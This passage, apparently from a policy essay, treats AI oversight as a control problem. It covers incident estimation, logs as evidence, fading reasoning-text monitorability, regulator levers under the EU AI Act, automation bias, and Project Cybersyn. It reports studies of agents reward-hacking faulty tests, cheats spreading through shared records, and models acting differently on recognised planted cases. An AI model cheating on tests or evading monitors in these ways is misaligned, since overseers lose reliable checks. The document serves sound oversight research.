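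A regulator can't tell from one discovery by outsiders how many similar incidents everyone has missed, but it could estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. For example, a company's monitors might record 40 incidents in a year while outside researchers find 10, four of which are already on the company's list. The company then seems to catch about 40% of incidents, so the total would be about 100, with 54 unknown to both groups. The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently. If both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, the true total is higher. The regulator also needs to see the company's full list, including the incidents that no law requires the company to report.

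### When a log counts as evidence

Janssen proposes that a log should count as evidence on a question of fact only if someone can read the legally relevant fact from it. Under this standard, it is not enough for companies to point to the enormous logs their agents produce. A log must sort events into the categories the law uses and record the relation between events on which the answer depends. An ordinary log records that an action took place, when, and whether the software permitted it.

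| Question | What an ordinary log leaves out |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's systems? | Which data the law protects and which channels lead outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the action and how much time they had |
| Was the agent's permission valid? | When someone granted, limited or withdrew it |

If a manager withdraws an agent's permission to make payments at 10:00 and the agent makes one at 10:05, the log may show only a payment that the software allowed. The log would look the same if the manager had never withdrawn the permission. Touchette and Lloyd's condition applies here again, because two states that matter produce the same reading. Making the log tamper-proof or recording more events of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the German case, a log of web requests would have shown that one agent was writing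 to another only if it also linked each post to the agents that later read it.

Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A log can have both and still be incomplete or false. The criterion also doesn't cover questions about patterns, such as whether a system treats groups of people fairly. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. The first panel gets a plain log, the second gets a log with links between events, and the third gets a log with links and legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations between events, the criterion is wrong or trivial. The July 2026 report contains no results. Real investigators can also read emails and contracts, so a plain log may be less of a handicap to them than to Janssen's panels. They have that advantage only after an incident, though, because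 a monitor that has to stop a payment at 10:05 depends on what the record contains then.

### Reasoning text as a sensor

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring teams read this text for signs of trouble, usually with the help of another model. The text is an unusually good sensor because it can reveal a plan before any action follows. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is close to Kalman's observability, but is a matter of degree.

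In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well but relied on features of current models that might not last, such as reasoning in text. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had tracked these features in pre-release tests of frontier models and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what a model is doing.

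A sensor can lose most of its value while it still seems to work. If a monitor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and both answers are equally likely and equally prone to error, each answer carries 0.53 bits of information. At 75% accuracy it carries 0.19 bits, nearly two-thirds less, and at 50% it carries none. The monitor may read the same amount of text in all three cases.

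An oversight body should therefore treat the accuracy of its sensors as an essential variable and set a limit for it. Staff can plant known incidents among the real cases every month and count how many the monitor catches. If they plant 100 cases a month, a fall from 90 caught to 75 is very unlikely to be chance. However, a model that recognises a planted case may behave differently. The body also needs sources that don't depend on a model's account of itself, such as network records and the access logs of the systems that the model's agents use.

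## Checking what the body can change

An oversight body may know that a company's internal models are dangerous and still have no way to make them safer. Kalman's test for controllability has the same form as the one for observability, but it checks how each lever affects the states rather than how each state affects the sensors.

### Adding levers to the two-state model

Take again the company whose internal risk, x₁, grows at rate g and adds to public risk, x₂, through releases at rate r, while public risk fades at rate d. Suppose a regulator can remove u₁ points of internal risk a month by restricting training, or u₂ points of public risk by restricting public models:

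dx₁/dt = g·x₁ − u₁

dx₂/dt = r·x₁ − d·x₂ − u₂

The table shows what each lever does directly, and the knock-on effect as that change works through the equations.

| Lever | Direct effect on x₁ | Direct effect on x₂ | Knock-on effect on x₁ | Knock-on effect on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | 0 | −1 | 0 | d |
| Training | −1 | 0 | −g | −r |

As with sensors, a lever passes on its own if the determinant of its four entries isn't zero. The lever on public models has determinant 0·d − (−1)·0 = 0, so it fails at any release rate. The lever on training has determinant (−1)·(−r) − 0·(−g) = r, so it passes as long as the company releases models.

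A regulator that measures and restricts only public models can therefore use the rates from earlier to calculate that internal risk is 50 points, but no order it gives about public models will lower that number. To hold public risk at 50 points, the regulator has to remove 5 points a month now. A year later, internal risk has doubled three times to 400 points, and the regulator has to remove 75 points a month to keep public risk at 50.

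Banning all releases would set r to zero. Public risk would then halve in about seven months, but internal risk would keep doubling every four months, and the regulator would lose its only means of estimating internal risk.

The lever on training has a limit too, because Kalman's test checks only whether a lever can bring the system to a chosen state, which is easier than keeping it there. Public risk stays constant only when releases add as much risk as fades, which at these rates happens when public risk is twice internal risk. With this lever alone, the regulator could hold internal risk at 25 points and public risk at 50, but it would need both levers to hold both risks at 50.

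When the rates are unknown, a designer can draw the same kind of diagram as for sensors, with an arrow from each lever to whatever it changes. The body can't control an essential variable that no path from a lever reaches. Even where a path exists, the lever may be too weak or too slow to control the variable.

### The levers that existing bodies have

A company's own staff have the most direct control. They can cut off an agent or pause training as soon as someone with the authority decides to. The American and British testing institutes rely on agreement and have no comparable power.

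According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the EU AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The European Commission's pages on *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the details.

| Article | Power | What it changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
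| 91 | Demand documents and information | Neither risk directly | Each request sets a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | Neither risk directly | Each request sets a deadline for access |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Mainly public risk | No deadline in the article |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company's incentives | After preliminary findings and a hearing |

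The first two powers are sensors. Before an evaluation, the AI Office can also ask a company about its internal testing and safeguards, so it may learn a good deal about internal risk. It has less power to change that risk. It could perhaps request better protection for a model's weights, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market.

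Requests under Article 93 have force because a company that ignores one risks a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that disagrees has a reason to go to court before it pays.

For high-risk uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification, most of the levers don't exist yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. December 2027 is 16 months after the AI Office gained its powers, long enough for about eight releases at one every 59 days. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many were late to prepare. Gao Ya (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March only eight member states had named their single point of contact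 to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025.

### Model weights that are already public

A recall works for a car because the owner can bring it back to the garage, but it doesn't work for a file. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model's weights and 99% of them delete their copies on request, 100 copies remain, and any one of those can be copied another 10,000 times.

Publication can increase the number of copies in circulation, but no regulator can reliably reduce it. Kalman's formula does not detect this problem because it assumes that every input can be adjusted in both directions. A designer therefore has to check separately whether each change can be undone.

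A regulator can require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. After publication, its useful options are to change the conditions around the copies. For example, it can ask hosting services to stop offering the model, which slows the spread, or help power companies fix weaknesses that the model could exploit.

### When a lever reaches its limit

Kalman's test also assumes that a lever can push as hard as necessary. Real levers saturate, meaning that they reach their maximum when more is still needed. Suppose the regulator can remove at most 10 points of internal risk a month. Risk that doubles every four months grows at a rate of 17.3% of its current level per month, so removing 10 points a month reduces risk only while it is below 57.7 points. If risk now stands at 50 points and the regulator does nothing, it will reach that threshold in about 25 days, and beyond it risk will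 keep growing even with the lever at full strength.

Fines saturate at their legal maximum. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of at most €600 million. If it expects to earn €1 billion by releasing a model without a safeguard, even the certainty of being fined will not deter it. The fine also gives a company that already expects the maximum no further reason to avoid making the breach worse.

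A saturated lever can also cause trouble later, a problem control engineers call windup. Suppose a company's engineers can complete four repairs a month and a regulator orders six a month for half a year. The backlog grows to 12 repairs, or three months' work. If the danger then passes and the orders stop, the engineers will still spend the next three months on repairs that may no longer be necessary. The regulator can avoid this by asking how many repairs the company can complete and cancelling old orders before it adds new ones.

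### All-or-nothing levers and graduated sanctions

A body whose only lever is drastic will often leave it unused. Suppose a model might cause €5 billion in harm, and banning it would prevent all of that harm at a cost of €1 billion. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 20%. Suppose the body could instead limit access temporarily, which would cost €50 million and prevent half the harm. The limit is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%, and it remains a better choice than the ban until that chance reaches 38%. With both levers, the body can act on much weaker evidence and rarely needs the ban.

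The AI Office can use its powers as a ladder of this kind. It can begin with an optional "structured dialogue" and accept a company's commitments, which the Commission can make binding. It can then request safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and fine a company that doesn't comply. Milder steps do less harm if the suspicion is wrong, and a company that knows a harsher step will follow has a reason to cooperate early.

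The drawback is delay. If a company takes two weeks to answer a request for information, the evaluation takes six weeks, and dialogue and repairs take four weeks each, the correction arrives after 16 weeks. A problem that doubles every four months will have nearly doubled by then. Article 93 doesn't make the dialogue compulsory or require the Commission to try safeguards before a restriction, so the AI Office can skip steps. It should decide in advance which signs of danger justify skipping them, because a company under investigation can always argue for another round of talks.

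### What the AI Act requires of a human override

Many rules rely on a lever of another kind, a person who can overrule the AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's version, which applies to high-risk systems. Their makers must enable the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly
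- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 is among the postponed rules, so none of these duties applies before December 2027.

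Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. An inspector can check that a stop button exists, but checking that someone "remains aware" of a bias is much harder. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard this duty would be to enforce, and finds that the Act's focus on the makers of AI systems doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

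Doubts about such rules predate the Act. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Green argued in a 2022 review that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms function as rubber stamps in practice. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) cites the same review and asks why the overseer has to be human. Salgado-Criado would first establish what makes oversight work, then give the job to people, machines or a mixture according to their speed, reliability, cost and precision. This order is sensible, but someone still has to measure how well people do the job.

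### How often people catch wrong outputs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked those seven only 59.6% of the time. They used some judgement, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport but only 21% let it announce in public that the user was travelling.

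These participants spent 142 seconds on all their decisions, or about eight seconds on each. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, one person working at that speed could approve every step of one agent but couldn't keep up with two.

Another group in the experiment set standing rules in advance and did worse, blocking about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yet participants under every design reported a lot of control, so an oversight body can't test an override by asking overseers whether they feel in charge. The simulation put no real money or data at risk, which may have made people less careful than they would be at work.

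Professionals make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%. The other group, for whom the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases, averaged 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered advice, it averaged about 62% on the other three.

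*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

These figures may not carry over to an oversight body. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Errors were also common in these experiments, whereas a reviewer at an AI company might see one serious error in thousands of actions and be less alert when it appears.

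### Training, time and authority

The usual reply is that people would oversee better under better conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. Overseers should know that they may override the system, practise on cases known to be wrong, and see information on the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system also should not hurt their careers. If managers judge overseers by the number of cases they close, an overseer who stops to investigate one will look slow.

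Training alone is the weakest of these remedies, since the physicians in Pakistan were trained and still followed bad advice. Giving people information when they make a decision has better support. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians again saw six cases with errors in three. Half learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true difference could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points.

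Incentives also help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them follow the advice less and answer correctly more often, but they still admitted ignorance far less than people without AI. Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance, but people prefer designs without this requirement.

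How much time reviewers have for each decision depends largely on how many decisions reach them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that approved everything, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers tire, sending them more decisions can make oversight less safe. Suppose 10 of an agent's 500 daily actions are harmful. A filter that sends the 50 most suspicious actions to a reviewer might include eight of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer who catches 90% of those would stop about seven. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 actions and catches half of the harmful ones would stop five.

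Even a rested reviewer may lose the skill to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that overseeing an automated system weakens the abilities that oversight needs, especially for rare events. Regular practice without the AI would help preserve them.

The planted cases that test a monitor can also test human reviewers, if staff measure how long the system takes to stop. If reviewers notice 60% of wrong outputs, override 80% of those they notice, and 90% of the overrides take effect in time, overrides prevent only 43% of the harm. Improving the stop command would then achieve little, because most of the failures happen before anyone uses it.

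### When rejecting a cheat doesn't stop it

A correction can also fix one action as intended without removing its cause. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each contained a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade working around it, so an honest agent had to fail or report the fault. In the first experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. That rose to 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

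In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated. Vaid describes no comparison group with a clean record for this experiment, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

Vaid's comparison of labels is stronger evidence. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but this fell to 68% when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In a separate experiment, 44% of the same model's agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat. If that baseline applies here, telling agents about the audit undid only about half of the increase in cheating that followed from showing them an accepted cheat.

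The reviewer could change the label, but other agents also learned how to pass the test from the code itself. Deleting the code might work better, though Vaid has not tried it. Starting afresh did help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

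The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the work is accepted.

An oversight body may have little time for this. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which fake proofs spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes and filed complaints, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop the spread.

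Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work. They also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which suggests that switching models could be more effective than rejecting a model's work. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company would have to test the replacement on its own tasks first.

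## Dividing decisions between levels, as in Chile's Project Cybersyn

In the Google DeepMind experiment, agents that found fake proofs could complain about them but couldn't stop them from spreading. An oversight body has the same weakness if the staff who notice a danger can't correct it and the people who could correct it never hear about it. In Stafford Beer's viable system model, people close to a problem get the first chance to solve it, and people further up hear only about the problems that remain. Sending every decision to the top wouldn't work, because a few senior officials can't deal with thousands of incidents.

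Beer tried to apply the model to Chile's nationalised industries in Project Cybersyn between 1971 and 1973. A military coup ended the project before most of the design was in use, so the project tested only part of the model.

### Beer's five functions

Beer called an organisation viable if it could keep a separate existence while its surroundings changed. He took the human nervous system as his pattern and concluded that all viable organisations need the same five functions. Beer wrote in *Brain of the Firm* that its title was already too narrow by 1972, because work had begun on applying the model to governments.

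The table gives the functions' definitions from *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016), with examples from a company that runs AI agents.

| Function | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Do the organisation's work and manage it from day to day | A team that runs coding agents and can stop them |
| Coordination | Keep the operating units from disrupting one another | A shared calendar for software updates |
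| Control | Agree targets, divide resources and step in if the whole organisation is at risk | A manager who assigns human reviewers to teams |
| Intelligence | Study the outside world and the future | Researchers who test what the next model can do |
| Policy | Set the organisation's purpose and settle conflicts between present and future needs | A board that decides whether to delay a launch |

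Control includes an audit channel. Operating units normally send summaries upward, and auditors check these by inspecting the units directly. For instance, if a team reports no misuse of passwords, an auditor can read a sample of its agents' logs.

Coordination limits what the units do without giving them orders. If two teams keep updating the same tool on the same night, a shared calendar prevents the clash. A manager has to decide only when the teams want something they can't share, such as the same reviewers.

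Control and intelligence often compete for resources. The manager may want all 20 reviewers to work on today's incidents, while the researchers want five of them to prepare for a model due in two months. If the manager always wins, the company will get better at supervising a model it is about to replace. When the manager and the researchers can't agree, policy has to decide.

In *Viable System Model*, Beer called recursion the central principle, meaning that "every viable system contains and is contained in a viable system". A team, the company it belongs to and the industry around them therefore each need all five functions. Beer also believed that he had found the necessary and sufficient conditions for viability, which would mean that an organisation can survive for long if and only if it has all five.

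Assigning real jobs to the functions is harder than drawing the diagram. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, recalls that the Chilean team, which he directed, couldn't tell from Beer's book whether quality control in a factory belonged to operations, control or intelligence. AI evaluation is similarly hard to place, because testers are auditing when they check a model already in use and doing intelligence work when they study one still in training. If an oversight body counts the same five testers under both functions, audits may take up all their time in a busy month and leave nobody studying the models in training.

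### Alerts with a time limit

*Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014), a history of the Chilean project, describes how Beer intended problems to move between levels. When an indicator left its normal range, only the manager of the affected firm would receive an alert. The manager would have a set time to deal with the problem in any way. If the indicator was still abnormal after that, the alert would go to the next level up. Beer called this alert an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

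Under Beer's rule, a problem moves up a level because it has lasted, not because it is large, as with an ordinary threshold. A unit therefore keeps its independence if it fixes a large problem quickly, but even a small problem reaches somebody with more power if the unit can't fix it.

The time allowed has to be short enough for the next level to act before the essential variable reaches its limit:

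longest time allowed = time until the limit − time to notice − time the next level needs

Suppose a fault in a fleet of agents affects 10 customer accounts at first, the number doubles every three hours, and the company's limit is 640 accounts. The fault reaches that limit after six doublings, or 18 hours. If the team checks its logs every four hours and head office needs six hours to correct a fault, the team can have at most eight hours to try to fix it before head office takes over.

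Suppose there are 200 such faults a month and the team needs six hours on average to fix one, with the same chance of success at every moment. After eight hours, about 26% of the faults remain, so head office receives 53 alerts a month. If the team checks its logs every hour instead, it detects faults earlier and can have 11 hours to fix them on its own, which reduces the alerts to 32 a month.

Some alerts shouldn't wait. If someone steals a model's weights, the team that ran the model can't get them back, so the alert should reach every level at once.

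### The five functions in AI oversight today

In AI oversight, each level's operating units are the bodies one level down. A company consists of teams that run models, a national regulator oversees companies, and an international body would oversee national regulators. The table shows who could perform each function.

| Function | Company | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
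| Operations | Teams that run models and agents | Companies | National regulators |
| Coordination | Shared logs and rules on access | Common reporting forms and deadlines | Common definitions of an incident |
| Control | Head of safety | Officials who can order repairs | Office that can require action from regulators |
| Audit | Staff who inspect logs directly | Inspectors who run their own tests | Inspectors who check regulators' results |
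| Intelligence | Researchers who test future models | Testing institute | Scientific panel |
| Policy | Board | Legislature and head of the regulator | Member governments |

The largest developers already monitor their agents, test new models and can pause training. Audit is less reliable. For example, OpenAI failed to notice its agents' posts on the German wiki.

The American federal government has intelligence but not control, because its testing centre can't order repairs. State laws provide some coordination because they share a definition of a critical safety incident, but their reporting deadlines differ.

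The EU comes closest to having the full set, with the AI Office's powers and the Commission's scientific panel, but its safety unit is small.

Outside the EU, control and audit are missing at the international level, because no international body can inspect a national regulator's work or make it act on a dangerous model. Testing institutes in different countries can still provide some coordination and intelligence by sharing methods and findings.

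The reporting deadlines in the American laws and the EU's code also don't depend on whether the company has solved the problem. Under Beer's rule, a problem passes to the next level if it isn't solved in time, so the regulator would have heard about the German wiki as soon as OpenAI's time to deal with it ran out, even if nobody could show any harm.

### The design of Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and wanted to make the country socialist by peaceful and constitutional means, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other private firms. The governing parties divided the management posts among themselves with little regard for competence, and some of the new managers were unqualified or corrupt.

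*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) recounts how Beer became involved. In July 1971, Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the new government who knew his work and could now apply it "on a national scale". Flores was a senior manager at Corfo, the state development agency that ran the nationalised firms. When Beer presented the model to Allende that November, the president insisted that the system be decentralised and anti-bureaucratic and that workers take part in it.

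One of Cybersyn's four parts was Cybernet, a network of telex machines that connected firms to Santiago. The team built it from machines that Chile had used to track satellites. Computers were scarce in the country, so the project used time on a single government mainframe. Each firm sent its figures only once a day, although Beer's early reports described control of the economy in real time.

The second part, Cyberstride, was software that checked those figures. Engineers visited factories, drew diagrams of how materials moved through them and chose about five important indicators. One was the daily share of workers absent, which the team used as a measure of social unease. Cyberstride discarded readings within the normal range and passed on the rest. It also checked for trends, so that managers could act before an indicator left its normal range.

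The width of that range determines the number of false alarms. If 100 firms each sent five indicators a day, the computer would receive 500 readings. If the readings were normally distributed and the limits were two standard deviations from the average, about 23 a day would cause an alarm even when nothing was wrong. Limits at three standard deviations would reduce that to one or two, but a real problem would have to grow larger before it caused an alarm.

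CHECO, the third part, was a simulator that would let officials try out economic policies before adopting them. The fourth was an operations room in Santiago, where seven people could sit in a circle and press large buttons to call up charts on the surrounding screens.

Together the parts were supposed to give Corfo all five functions. Committees for industries such as textiles and steel were the operating units. The telex network and Cyberstride provided coordination, Corfo's general managers handled control, and the simulator and operations room were for intelligence. Corfo's most senior officials made policy. Beer's team planned the same structure for each committee, firm and factory but never built it at those levels.

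### What the government used before the coup

According to Medina, 26.7% of the nationalised firms belonged to the system "to some degree" by May 1973, and these firms earned half of the sector's revenue. The figure comes from Allende's message to Congress that month. It doesn't show how many of those firms sent data every day, let alone how many used the results. Team members were very frustrated at having to keep reminding managers to send their data.

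The figures were also older than the phrase "real time" suggests. Processing on the first mainframe took more than 48 hours at times. Espejo writes that data and reports arrived with a few days' delay, which the team called "almost real time". This was still much faster than earlier economic statistics, which had taken about six months. A delay of a few days is short enough to notice a growing shortage of raw materials but too long to deal with a machine breakdown.

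The time-limited alert doesn't seem to have worked as Beer intended. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, processed them and sent the results to Corfo's control room. His office didn't notify the firms' managers or follow Beer's procedure for alerts. Corfo therefore heard about problems that managers might have solved themselves if they had been alerted first. Medina's history doesn't record how often a manager or an official corrected something because of an alert.

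The telex network was much more useful. In October 1972 truck owners, shopkeepers and professional associations went on strike against the government and threatened to paralyse the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials and members of the Cybersyn team followed about 2,000 telex messages a day. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at Corfo, said the network let the government coordinate 200 trucks with loyal drivers to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

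The government survived the strike, but nobody can say what would have happened without the network. Allende also brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, and the people who praised the network were on the government's side. The strike is good evidence that a fast channel helped people share scarce trucks. People in an emergency centre read the messages and decided what to do, so the strike didn't test Cyberstride's alarms or the five functions.

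| Part | What people tried | What they never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Regular use, including during the strike | Control of the economy in real time |
| Cyberstride | Daily processing of figures from some firms | Alerts that gave managers the first chance to act |
| CHECO | Experimental runs on national statistics | Use in a government decision |
| Operations room | A prototype with few working functions, finished in December 1972 | Regular use by decision-makers |
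| Five functions at every level | Plans and diagrams | Whether firms or the economy did better with them |
| Workers' participation | Use of production figures in a few factories | Training for workers' committees across the sector |

The simulator's early results didn't match expectations, and Beer's team blamed out-of-date statistics. Getting data faster might have helped, but the model could also have been wrong, and the project ended before anyone found out.

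On September 8, 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. The coup came three days later. The armed forces tried to understand the system, failed and dismantled the room.

Even a finished Cybersyn probably couldn't have prevented Chile's economic crisis. It measured production, but much of the trouble came from inflation, hoarding, the black market, strikes and American foreign policy. In Ashby's terms, it lacked requisite variety, because its managers couldn't measure or correct many of the disturbances.

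### The dispute over centralisation

Critics said Cybersyn would concentrate power in Santiago. In January 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* compared it to Orwell's Big Brother, and another magazine, *Qué Pasa*, announced that the government was controlling people by computer. The British publications *New Scientist* and *Science for People* also called it too centralised.

The planner and philosopher Werner Ulrich made a deeper objection in 1983. He argued that the reasoning behind the viable system model creates inhuman conditions that dominate people and take away their ability to act for themselves. Schwaninger and Scheef summarise this criticism but set it aside because it concerns values and not evidence. That is reasonable in a statistical test, but it doesn't answer Ulrich, because an organisation can survive very well while treating its members badly.

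Beer believed that the design gave firms almost complete control over their own operations. Officials would see only abnormal figures, and only after a manager had failed to correct them. Workers would help build the models of their own factories, and Beer later argued that they should learn to do so without experts. He also proposed giving a sample of households a device to signal approval or disapproval of televised political speeches, so that the government would respond to opposition rather than repress it.

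Events in the factories support the critics' view more than Beer's. Engineers had instructions to work with workers' committees, but often condescended to them or dealt only with managers. Most workers never learned that the system existed. An engineer who modelled textile factories wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the project as a way to make traditional management more efficient.

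One exception was Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, where workers used the production figures to argue for bonuses and to encourage collective output. But the factory stopped all work on Cybersyn when the manager who supported it left.

Beer answered his critics by distinguishing the tools from the government reform meant to accompany them. In a paper of April 1973, he warned that the tools could become "instruments of oppression" if people took the invention apart and used only some of them. He had reason to worry, because the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems. Espejo defends the project on similar grounds in *Cybersyn*, arguing that managers in a hierarchy often reduce complexity by coercion, as in the Soviet system, and that Cybersyn was a choice to support communities and firms instead.

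If these replies are right that the same tools can free or oppress people depending on who adopts them, then the critics are right that the technology itself provides no protection. Beer also accepted that one division's needs must sometimes give way to those of others, and that only the top level could resolve such conflicts.

Setting the time limit on alerts to zero would be enough to end the units' independence, because head office would receive every alert immediately. With no limit, head office would never hear about problems that the units can't solve. The telex machines, software and diagram would be the same in both cases, so the units' power depends on who can change the limit. In Chile, the project's engineers chose it, and the firms had no guarantee that it would stay the same.

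### Later evidence on the model

Espejo kept working on these ideas in Britain after the coup. His company sold an improved version of Cyberstride, but clients were more interested in help with understanding how their organisations worked. In Uruguay, by contrast, a team set out to apply cybernetics to national government, and its main achievement was a version of the software that followed economic indicators for the president's office. Espejo regards this as useful information management that left the organisation of government largely unchanged. As a consultant who advised on organisation, he had a professional interest in that conclusion, but the Chilean project had produced much the same result.

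Most other evidence comes from case studies by people who used the model and were pleased with it. Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published failures, probably because people don't publish them. Two earlier doctoral theses tried broader tests. One found that the intelligence function helped start-ups survive, although its results were mixed. The other found a strong link between the five functions and how long informal groups of experts at Siemens lasted.

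Schwaninger and Scheef surveyed people at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, most of them senior managers or owners. They received 349 completed questionnaires and used 261. Forty questions concerned the functions, such as whether a unit was responsible for its own profits and whether the company checked its strategy against changes outside. The survey measured viability by asking about the firm's culture, using scales between pairs such as "open" and "closed" or "modest" and "arrogant".

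The coefficients in the table show how strongly each function was associated with a healthier culture, controlling for the other functions and the firm's size and age. The paper describes them as standardised, and a coefficient of zero means no relationship.

| Function | All 261 firms | 181 firms with 50 or more people | 80 smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Coordination | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
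| Control and audit | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Intelligence | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Policy | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Together with size and age, the five functions accounted for about 49% of the differences in culture between firms. As Beer's theory predicts, stronger operations, coordination, intelligence and policy all went with a better culture, though the result for intelligence in the smaller firms could be due to chance. Stronger control did not go with a better culture, and in the smaller firms it went with a worse one, a result unlikely to be due to chance.

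Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that modern firms exercise control through teams and networks, which their questions didn't capture. That may be true, but they also conclude that the survey strongly supports the theory. If all five functions are supposed to be necessary, the failure of one in the test should weaken that support. Unfortunately for anyone designing an oversight body, there is no result for audit, because the statistical analysis couldn't separate it from control.

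The survey's main weakness is that the same person described both the firm's functions and its culture. Managers who like their firm may give high marks to both. The overall score for the functions correlated at 0.56 with the score for culture. If satisfaction with the firm correlated at 0.75 with each score, it would produce the full correlation even if the functions had no effect. An influence that strong is unlikely, but a weaker one could still explain part of the result. Financial results would have been a more independent measure, but the managers' figures for the previous three years were inconclusive.

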